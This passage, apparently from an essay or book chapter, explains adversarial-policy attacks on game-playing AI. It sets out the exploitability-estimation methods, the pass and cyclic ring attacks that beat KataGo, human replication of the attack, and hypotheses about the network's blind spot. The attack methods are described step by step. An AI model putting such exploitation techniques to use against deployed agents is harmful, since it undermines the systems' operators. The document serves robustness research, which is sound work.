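Wang and colleagues point out that, under the hypothesis, results among players as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, yet their adversary beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. Both findings can be true because the clusters are ordered only as wholes. The best mixture of agents from a higher cluster at least breaks even against any mixture from a lower one, but an individual agent in the higher cluster can still lose to an individual in the lower one. This ordering therefore doesn't protect someone who deploys a single frozen agent.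 Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm that searches for ways to beat its current opponents may find a very weak strategy that does so.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

At about the same time as the KataGo attack, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) developed a general method for estimating an agent's worst-case performance. The method freezes the agent and trains an adversary against it with AlphaZero's procedure, except that on the frozen agent's turns, the search takes a move from that agent's own policy instead of assuming a strong reply.

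Games with hidden information need another step, because the adversary can't see the agent's cards. Since the method can query the agent's policy, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given what the agent has done. If strong and weak hands are equally common and the agent raises with 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, a raise means a strong hand 80% of the time. The search samples hands in these proportions and plays out each continuation.

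The researchers first tested the method on agents simple enough that the best possible score against them was known or could be estimated. The method usually earned at least 95% of that score against a player moving at random, and between 94.9% and 99.9% against policies partway to equilibrium in seven small games. Its worst result was 77%, against a no-limit poker player that always raises. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers could compare this result only with an upper limit on the best possible score.

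A trained adversary won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A player who folded every hand would lose 750. An older attack designed specifically for poker had won up to 4,020 from the original Slumbot when the attacker could only check or call in the first two betting rounds. Slumbot was evidently very exploitable, but the comparison suggests that a trained adversary can win far less than the strongest possible attack would.

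One experiment compared two AlphaZero-style Go agents, one that learned its value output from final results and another that learned it from value estimates 25 steps ahead. The first agent was weaker, winning 23.25% of games against the second, a gap of about 207 Elo points. But the trained adversary beat the weaker agent in about 20% of games and the stronger one in about 40%. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent was less exploitable, and that a developer who looked only at head-to-head results would pick the more vulnerable agent.

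Their general point is right, but this is weak evidence for it. A win rate below 50% doesn't show that the victim is exploitable at all, and the 20% and 40% figures may only reflect how far the attack had progressed when training stopped. Timbers and colleagues then trained an adversary in stages, starting against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and working up to 800, and its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. By the calculation above, those win rates imply exploitability of at least 0.40 and 0.15. Wang and colleagues estimate that this copy of AlphaZero, with 800 simulations, plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

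A policy's exploitability measures how much it can lose to an opponent, but not how hard its weaknesses are to find. In Leduc, a toy version of poker, Timbers and colleagues trained adversaries against two policies with nearly equal exploitability. One always folded (exploitability 1) and the other was an unfinished equilibrium policy (1.01). Learning to beat the second was much harder. This difference might matter a lot to an operator who can limit how often outsiders play against an agent.

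### Training for the worst case

Poker researchers have long trained programs directly for low exploitability, because a predictable poker player is easy to beat. Their standard method is counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision point, the program tracks its regret for every action, meaning how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there. It then shifts probability toward the actions with higher regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these policies converges to an equilibrium, generally faster than fictitious play. Adapting the method to neural networks is difficult, partly because estimating regrets from sampled games gives very noisy training data.

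Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a pool of policies instead. The algorithm finds an equilibrium mixture of these policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. If each new policy is an exact best response, the mixture eventually becomes unexploitable, but this can take many rounds, and each round is a complete reinforcement-learning run.

Population training is a looser version of the same idea. The agent faces many opponents at once so that it can't succeed by countering just one style. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with the agents they had sampled, repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest agent in almost every case. There is no simple way to find that size without searching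 the whole game tree. Czempin and Gleave tested population training against adversaries in two simple games and found that attackers needed more training to beat the victims, with larger populations giving more protection. They measured how much training an attack needed, which doesn't establish how bad the worst case was.

A fourth approach, regularization, keeps ordinary self-play but discourages the policy from becoming too predictable or changing too quickly. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, chooses each new policy as

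$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta}\Big]$$

The first term favors actions with a high value *q*. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to pull the policy toward a fixed reference ρ, often one that chooses evenly among all actions. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull toward even choice makes the policy spiral inward and settle instead of circling endlessly.

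For years it was hard to tell which of these methods worked best with neural networks, because researchers computed exact exploitability only in toy games and otherwise relied on matches between programs. Match results are hard to interpret when they can be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability in five larger games, typically in 30 to 90 seconds. The games are a version of Liar's Dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and 3 by 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each has about 6 million to 27 million distinct situations in which a player might have to act.

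They compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game. Three were ordinary policy-gradient methods, which shift probability toward actions that bring more reward. These included magnetic mirror descent and Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm used for the simulated robots. The specialized methods did not beat them. The network version of counterfactual regret minimization did badly in every game, and PSRO did badly in most, though it found an exact equilibrium in some runs of one Hex variant. The network version of fictitious play sometimes matched or came close to the policy-gradient methods, but usually did worse.

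This result is surprising because researchers have often described plain self-play as unsound in games with hidden information. It may also depend on how the tests were run. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of each specialized approach, stopped every run at 10 million steps while exploitability was still falling, and used four similar games. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) compared seven algorithms on eight games and got the opposite result. Two policy-gradient methods reached an exploitability of 0.01 in a tiny poker game but did poorly in more complex ones, while neural-network versions of counterfactual regret minimization converged faster than fictitious play. But the policy-gradient methods in that comparison were different and older, and neither study tested the other's best algorithms. Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement,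 since the policy-gradient methods that did well used more randomness than is typical in single-player problems.

### Stratego, where nobody can compute the answer

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepNash learned the game by self-play, using a form of regularization called R-NaD. Google DeepMind (2022) described its play as converging to a Nash equilibrium and therefore "very hard for an opponent to exploit". It supported this claim with DeepNash's top-three all-time ranking among human experts on a large online platform, which measures average performance. When Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability in smaller games, R-NaD sometimes matched ordinary policy-gradient methods but was usually more exploitable.

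Ataraxos, a newer program that cost a few thousand dollars to train, has faced a more demanding test. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in 20 games over three weeks. They told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, gave him time to prepare between games and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

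Ataraxos also uses regularized self-play, starting with strong regularization and large updates, then reducing both. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularization too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. A developer who looked only at the early gains in strength might well have preferred that version.

The match was much closer to an adversarial test than a normal tournament is, because a very strong player was actively looking for weaknesses in a frozen opponent, but he had only 20 games to find one. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports longer series in a real-time strategy game where players see only part of the map. The agent, trained by plain policy-gradient self-play, beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Even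 the 256 games in the longer series are very few compared with the number an adversary plays in training, and a person trying to win a match has little reason to use dozens of games to try moves that look absurd.

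## How weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for about a million games against KataGo, roughly 4,000 times as many as in the longest of those human series. They chose KataGo expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit, partly because Go programs are already rewarded for coping with opponents who are trying to beat them.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

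The attack trains an adversary with AlphaZero's cycle of searching, playing and learning, but the adversary's opponent in every game is a frozen KataGo network. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns too would teach it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also modified the tree search, much as Timbers and colleagues did for their attack on AlphaZero. The adversary chooses its own moves in the tree with the usual formula. At positions where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's network and samples a reply from the network's policy output.

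Suppose a trap works only if KataGo answers with one particular bad move, and KataGo's policy output gives that move a probability of 95%. A normal search looks for the opponent's best reply, so with enough visits it finds the refutation and abandons the trap. The modified search follows the bad reply in about 95 of every 100 simulations, so the trap keeps a high average value and the adversary plays it.

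This sampling version treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead. That is nearly exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. A recursive version instead runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one only in some tests.

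The adversary's network started from random weights, which steers training toward exploiting the opponent's weaknesses instead of just playing Go better. The network was also small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's newest network at the time.

An adversary that starts as a random network loses practically every game against a strong opponent, so wins and losses alone would teach it almost nothing. KataGo's extra outputs for score and ownership let the adversary learn even from games it lost. It also trained on a curriculum of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against an early one and move on when it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, KataGo then began to search, with 2 visits a move at first and eventually 131,072. Once KataGo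 was searching, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### The pass attack

The first training run took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work on a V100, a graphics processor common in data centers. KataGo's newest network had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, so the attack used about 0.13% as much computation. Without search, that network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. After some 92,000 training games, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against it in that setting.

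The adversary secures one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters a few weak stones there. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. Instead, KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the computer rules, the uncaptured stones keep KataGo from scoring the empty points around them, while the adversary's corner counts in full, so the adversary wins.

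In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. A neural network can evaluate these positions correctly, since the adversary's value output predicted a win rate of 98.6% and the actual rate was 98.8%.

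Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any others, and that its optional settings for human-style play were switched off. That answers the charge of unfairness, but the objection is still partly right, because the attack barely tests KataGo's ability to fight over stones and territory.

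The fault was also easy to find. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that played random legal moves around the edge of the board. Playing as White and helped by komi, it won 45% of its games against KataGo's newest network without search. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to this script and to another that played random legal moves anywhere on the board. A little search mostly fixed the problem. When KataGo used 8 visits, the trained adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it used the recursive search. With 32 visits, KataGo no longer lost to it.

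The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. In ordinary play, the patched version was almost as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both had 2,048 visits.

The patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A player with no other useful moves should pass, but the patched KataGo often couldn't. One experimental adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched version but lost to the original.

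### From crowded groups to rings

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against patched KataGo, and for a while it seemed to be failing. In an online discussion of the work, Gleave and colleagues say they considered cancelling the run and kept it going partly because they had idle processors. The adversary's win rate jumped a few days later.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reviewed games from across this run. After around 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by leading it to build a large group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo often made the fatal mistake of filling one of its last two liberties to connect two groups. The attack hardly ever worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

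By about 270 million steps, the adversary had mostly switched to what is now known as the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. A simplified ring looks like this, with White as the adversary:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  .  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The black ring has one liberty left, the empty point inside it. If White plays there, it captures all sixteen black stones. If Black plays there first, it captures the eight white stones inside, and the ring has plenty of room to live. In real games the ring is usually larger and less regular, and the danger starts much earlier, when KataGo still has many ways to save the ring.

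Even then, the adversary did not beat KataGo with substantial search until nearly 500 million training steps. It began to win when it started producing rings that were doomed several moves before the capture.

Early in this run, the adversary learned to beat one of the weakest networks in the curriculum, but its win rate against that network fell as its methods improved against stronger ones. Pelrine's explanation is that the weak network often makes defensive moves when it is far ahead, even if it doesn't need to, and some of these happen to save the threatened group. Human beginners do the same. The stronger networks play elsewhere for more points, which is usually better Go.

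### One game, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis* includes a typical game in which patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary, a version from 498 million steps into training, played White with 600 visits.

White's first moves are poor. By move 9, KataGo's value output gives Black more than a 90% chance of winning, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage.

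On move 20, White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. White plays most of its other moves near the edges, which gives KataGo the center. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the area that it can ignore White's moves there without apparent risk.

On move 74, White begins to use the dead stones. KataGo's stones form a loop around them in the upper left, and White surrounds the loop from outside over more than 100 moves. KataGo could save the loop at any point during this time and win by a huge margin. The saving moves are simple enough that a player with only a few months' experience might find one.

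After White's move 189, KataGo can no longer save the ring, and Black's lead is gone. White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

In most games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth. In another game, with 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The players were fighting a ko, which may explain some of the swings.

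### What more search does

The final adversary, with 600 visits a move, had these results:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

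The adversary did slightly better against the original KataGo than against the patched version it had trained against, so its success doesn't depend on the patch.

More search clearly helps KataGo, but not nearly enough. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, and a 72% result in 50 games is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 84%. The difference between those two rows could therefore be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Ten million visits also take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so hardly anyone would play that way.

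Pelrine also examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 5,000 visits it chose a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 in eight. A patient user could run 500,000 visits.

The improvement is slow probably because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to follow the right line of play almost to the capture to detect the danger, and each extra move adds many alternatives.

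The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. Pelrine compared 25 games in which an earlier version beat KataGo at low search with 25 in which the final version beat it at ten million visits. On average, the ring was already lost 6.4 moves before its capture in the low-search games and 8.4 moves before in the high-search games. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

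A further test suggests that more computing power alone would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, again choosing the last point at which it could still have won. They gave KataGo a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. It still chose a losing move in all five positions.

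The adversary gains little from searching more. Against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. A better model of KataGo's replies may matter more. In five of the nine games the adversary lost to KataGo with a million visits, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues tried those five positions again with the recursive search, the adversary found a correct move in every one. Ten simulated KataGo visits were enough in two of the positions, but one required 100,000. A better attack would therefore probably win more often than the table shows.

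### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also played the adversary, without retraining it, against two other open-source programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. According to FAR AI's *Transfer*, Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000. Both should be superhuman at these settings. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

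These win rates look small until you ask what kind of player normally achieves them. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap *d* gives

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576$$

Tony Wang, the first author, made the comparison with the world's top player, then rated 3,828. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,250, enough for the world's top 250 at the time. The team estimated ELF OpenGo's rating as at least 4,395, and winning 3.5% of games against a 4,395-rated opponent implies a rating of about 3,820, roughly level with the top player.

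With only five wins, the true win rate could be as low as 1%. Even a 1% win rate against the top human would imply a professional's rating, but the adversary is much weaker than that. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. (He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times.) The team also had the cyclic adversary play over 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server. It ended up ranked around 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank (lower kyu numbers are better).

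The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo. A more accurate model might have helped, though Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games. It also lacked a correct model of ELF OpenGo, yet it still won a few games against that program. No single rating can account for both those wins and its losses to a novice.

The low transfer rates are probably not mainly due to other programs evaluating rings more accurately than KataGo does. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu says that he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, and that they all misjudged the same ring positions. Wu therefore knew about the misjudgment before the attack, but nobody seems to have known that an opponent could force it in game after game.

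An experienced Go player who replied to Gleave and colleagues gave a more convincing explanation for the low rates. For most of the game, the adversary is in a lost position and needs its opponent not to disrupt the plan by accident. It has learned which moves KataGo tends to choose, and a different program may choose others. The adversary also blunders after reaching a winning position, because KataGo rarely punishes them. Another program might find the right reply by chance, even if it misjudges the ring just as badly.

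### People learn the attack

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help. He is a strong amateur, ranked 6 dan, but far below the level normally needed to beat a top program. His target was JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available to play on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

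He then gave JBXKata005 a handicap of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. Shin Jin-seo received only two stones for his match against KataGo.

The human version of the attack has a few steps:

- Build a small group and let the program surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring.
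- Surround the ring from outside.
- Make sure that the program can't save the ring before its evaluation changes.
- Keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position where KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits.

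Pelrine didn't find the weakness alone, as press coverage made clear in headlines such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The bot helped him prepare, a common use of computers in chess and Go, but he had to find his own moves during the games. Since he could apply the idea against different programs and from very different starting positions, the adversarial bot had evidently found a general strategy rather than a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network.

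Other players soon repeated it. According to the same forum thread, a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attempt about two months before Pelrine's results made the news. By the time the paper appeared in 2023, people had used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. The commenter who explained the low transfer rates thought that most people were much worse than the adversary at setting up a ring, because they had practiced less against any particular program. But once they reached a winning position, they usually removed the program's remaining chances instead of counting on it to miss them.

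### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or six years on a single V100. This is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's newest network, even though the adversary plays at only 17 kyu. Most of the adversary's computation went into making KataGo search deeply during the later stages of training, and the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version that used 4.7% of KataGo's computation won 64.6% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and another that used 7.6% won 94%.

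The attacker also needed gray-box access to KataGo throughout the training. The owner of a private program could refuse such access. That protection is limited if a similar program is public, since Pelrine needed only JBXKata005's moves during the games.

Wang and colleagues concede that the trained adversary is specialized. It beats only some KataGo networks, and only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where there is room to build a ring. It also stopped working well once KataGo's developers added ring positions to the training, although FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes new attacks that beat the retrained program. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, which only attacks on strong agents in other games and settings could test.

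## What makes a failure alien

Any strong player can lose to someone who has studied their games, so a defeat alone isn't strange. What is strange about KataGo's lost rings is that the program overlooks a danger that a beginner might see. An alien failure is a confident error by a strong agent in a situation that a much weaker human handles correctly. A failure fits this description if:

- a much weaker human would avoid the error in the same position;
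- the agent is confident while making it;
- the agent's strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to whether it will make it.

Most failures lack at least one of these features.

| Case | Would a much weaker human get it right? | Is the player confident? | Does general strength predict the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess master leaves the queen where a pawn can take it | Yes | Usually | Yes |
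| A Go position that baffles professionals | No | Sometimes | Partly |
| A visual illusion | No | Yes | No |
| KataGo's ring | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Masters make silly-looking blunders like this one far less often than beginners do, and usually when they are tired or short of time. An opponent can't cause one at will, and the master would see the pawn if the same position came up the next day.

Many races between groups trying to capture each other are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives, as David Wu, the creator of KataGo, points out in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to repair it. A program may confidently misread such a race, but a weaker human would do no better.

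The visual illusion is harder to classify. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in tails, and intelligence doesn't prevent the error. But weaker humans see the same thing, so the error isn't alien to us. It might be alien by the standard of a machine that measures lines by counting pixels. The definition is relative to humans because people tend to judge an agent by imagining a person with the same abilities, which misleads them when the agent makes errors that a person wouldn't.

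Image classifiers provide a clearer case of alien failure. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes a network that confidently labels a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, though a child would presumably call it an orange squiggle.

### How well the ring fits

The evidence that weaker humans would save the ring is good but mostly indirect. It rests on Pelrine's judgment and on the adversary's losses to novices. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also describes newer versions of the attack, with different shapes inside the ring, as easy for a human to handle. A cleaner test would give beginners the critical positions and count how many they solve. The results might vary by position, because the traps that beat KataGo at high visit counts are more complicated than those that beat it at low counts.

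Strength in ordinary play doesn't protect KataGo much. Going from no search to 4,096 visits adds well over 1,700 Elo points by the earlier estimate, yet the adversary still won nearly every game. KataGo's occasional wins don't show much understanding either. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits, and in every one KataGo had built a ring or something one stone short of a ring. In four games the adversary could have captured the ring, at once or on its next turn, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Those moves may have been deliberate rescues, but most were also moves a player would make to tidy up a game already won.

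KataGo's confidence is easier to measure, because the program gives a winning probability at every turn. A standard score for such a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% forecast of a win scores −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, if the player loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's score was much worse than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's own forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident, so a network can learn to make suitably uncertain forecasts about these games.

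KataGo's 99% estimate was wrong in two different ways. In the game described earlier, it was a reasonable assessment of the position until White's move 189, since a competent player would have won from there, and it was a bad forecast only because KataGo wasn't going to play the saving move. After move 189, the assessment was wrong too. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the program's estimate can stay high for many moves after the game is beyond saving. Someone watching the estimate would get no warning while there was still time to act.

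### Where the misjudgment shows up in the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network, which is convolutional. It processes the board in a long series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbors. In the version they studied, each layer had 256 channels, each of which is a separate board-sized grid of numbers.

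Researchers made pairs of Go positions that were almost identical, except that one had a ring of stones and the other didn't. In one pair, from a real game, changing the color of a single stone broke the ring. This moved the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves, any group's liberties or which groups were alive. A human player would judge the two positions alike, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated them very differently.

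When the ring broke, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. The researchers then kept the ring position fixed and compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. All nine were similar up to about layer 11. The ring-trained versions differed sharply from the others around layer 21, and in layer 26 the newest version differed from the original in the same few channels.

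Two further comparisons make it unlikely that these channels simply respond to any altered stone. When the ring was safely alive, the channels still differed visibly, but more faintly. When the ring was already broken and the researchers made an irrelevant change nearby, the channels showed nothing unusual.

This is good evidence that the network processes rings differently, but it comes from a handful of positions and doesn't establish what causes the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues say that the channels in layer 26 may not be the original cause, since the versions diverge several layers earlier. Testing whether the channels cause the misjudgment would require altering them and checking whether KataGo's evaluation improves.

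### Counting around a ring

To explain the failure, David Wu hypothesizes that the network learns to keep running totals of liberties, which it passes from stone to stone. Information in a convolutional network mostly moves one point per layer, so no single layer covers the whole of a large group, and the network has to combine partial results. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of 4 to the west. Other totals move from west to east.

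One way to write this down is to let ℓ_i be the number of liberties touching stone *i*, and m_{i→j} the total passed from stone *i* to its neighbor *j*:

$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

The sum covers the other stones in the group that touch *i*, except *j*, so a total never goes straight back to the stone it came from. Each stone's estimate is its own liberties plus all the totals that arrive there.

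In a T-shaped group of four stones, B is in the middle and touches A, C and D. A has one liberty, C has two, D has one and B has none, and no two stones share a liberty. B receives totals of 1, 2 and 1 from its neighbors, which add up to the correct count of 4. A receives a total of 3 from C and D through B, and adding A's own liberty also gives 4. The method works on any branching group because every path through the group ends.

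In a ring of 16 stones with three liberties, the estimate for a stone with no liberty of its own is too high. After 15 steps, the totals arriving clockwise and counterclockwise have each collected the liberties of all the other stones, so each total is 3 and the estimate is 6. A ring has no end at which the totals would stop, so after 31 steps the estimate is 12. KataGo's network had 40 blocks of layers, enough for totals to go around a ring of this size more than once. A group with 12 liberties looks almost impossible to capture, while one with three may be close to death.

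Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of points and forget to mark those already visited. The code works on branching structures but fails on loops. Counting correctly takes extra memory, so Wu expects it to be harder for a neural network to learn.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. He took boards that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while keeping the stones inside it surrounded, and the misjudgment consistently went away. It didn't matter whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside. One Go player had doubted the hypothesis because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the failures occur when there is a large ring and not whenever there are interior liberties. Small rings, like the stones around a one-point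 eye, cause no trouble because a few network layers are enough to cover them and they appear in practically every game.

The hypothesis also has to explain why so much training never corrected the error. Wu says the error almost never mattered. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case turns up every few years and usually makes the Go news. Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that even when a ring appears, it is often alive anyway, so the faulty method still judges it correctly.

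At a rate of 0.1%, the 4.2 million games in KataGo's original training run would have included about 4,200 with vulnerable rings. The real number was probably much lower. In December 2022, Wu arranged for about 0.08% of new training games to start from ring positions, and he reports that the network's judgment of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Such a change would be hard to explain if rings had already been nearly that common in training.

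Wu says he is more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, even if some details are wrong.

### What is still conjecture

Nobody seems to have found the running totals in a Go network. There is also reason to doubt that KataGo literally miscounts liberties. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, notes that KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, while Leela Zero has to work them out from the stones. Wu, posting as lightvector in an older forum exchange with Spight, wrote that blind spots about liberty shortages disappear, as far as he could tell, when a network gets the counts as input, but KataGo still misjudges rings.

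Wu's comments on the Leela Zero study suggest a way around this. He recommends looking at eyes before liberties, because his own experiments suggest that the network makes the same error with eyes. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so if the network counts a ring's only eye twice, it will rate the ring as completely safe. That would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than miscounted liberties would, since a group with many liberties can still die if it is surrounded and has no eyes.

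He also doubts that the networks use a single algorithm. Expert players care less about literal liberties than about how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which depends on preparatory moves and ko fights. A network probably learns many overlapping rules of thumb for estimating this, and they almost always work. The running total may summarize fairly well how those rules fail on rings, even if the network doesn't compute it.

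Convolution now looks like a weaker explanation than it did when Wu proposed it, because a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, also lost rings. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu emphasizes data, arguing that rings are rare in self-play and that what a network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. This part of his account has held up better, but it doesn't explain every blind spot, since the later gift attack doesn't use rings.

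Studying the networks in more detail could settle some of this. The Leela Zero study looked at ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome can depend on a single distant stone. It found one channel, very early in the network, that was overwhelmingly important for judging whether such a stone would stop the chase, but it left the counting of liberties as an open problem. Some newer work uses chess, where a strong program can check any position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies how an eight-layer network handles knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and finds that the parts responsible lie deeper in the network at higher skill levels. The same sort of analysis on rings would test Wu's hypothesis.

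### Would people fail in the same way?

The adversary played about a million games against KataGo, which never learned from them. No human has ever had those advantages over another human, and perhaps anyone facing such an adversary would look foolish.

In an online discussion of the attack, one participant imagined a perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. In any position, it would play the move Carlsen would play, and it would remember nothing from one game to the next. An attacker could train an adversary against the simulator for millions of games, memorize what the adversary had learned, and then play the real Carlsen.

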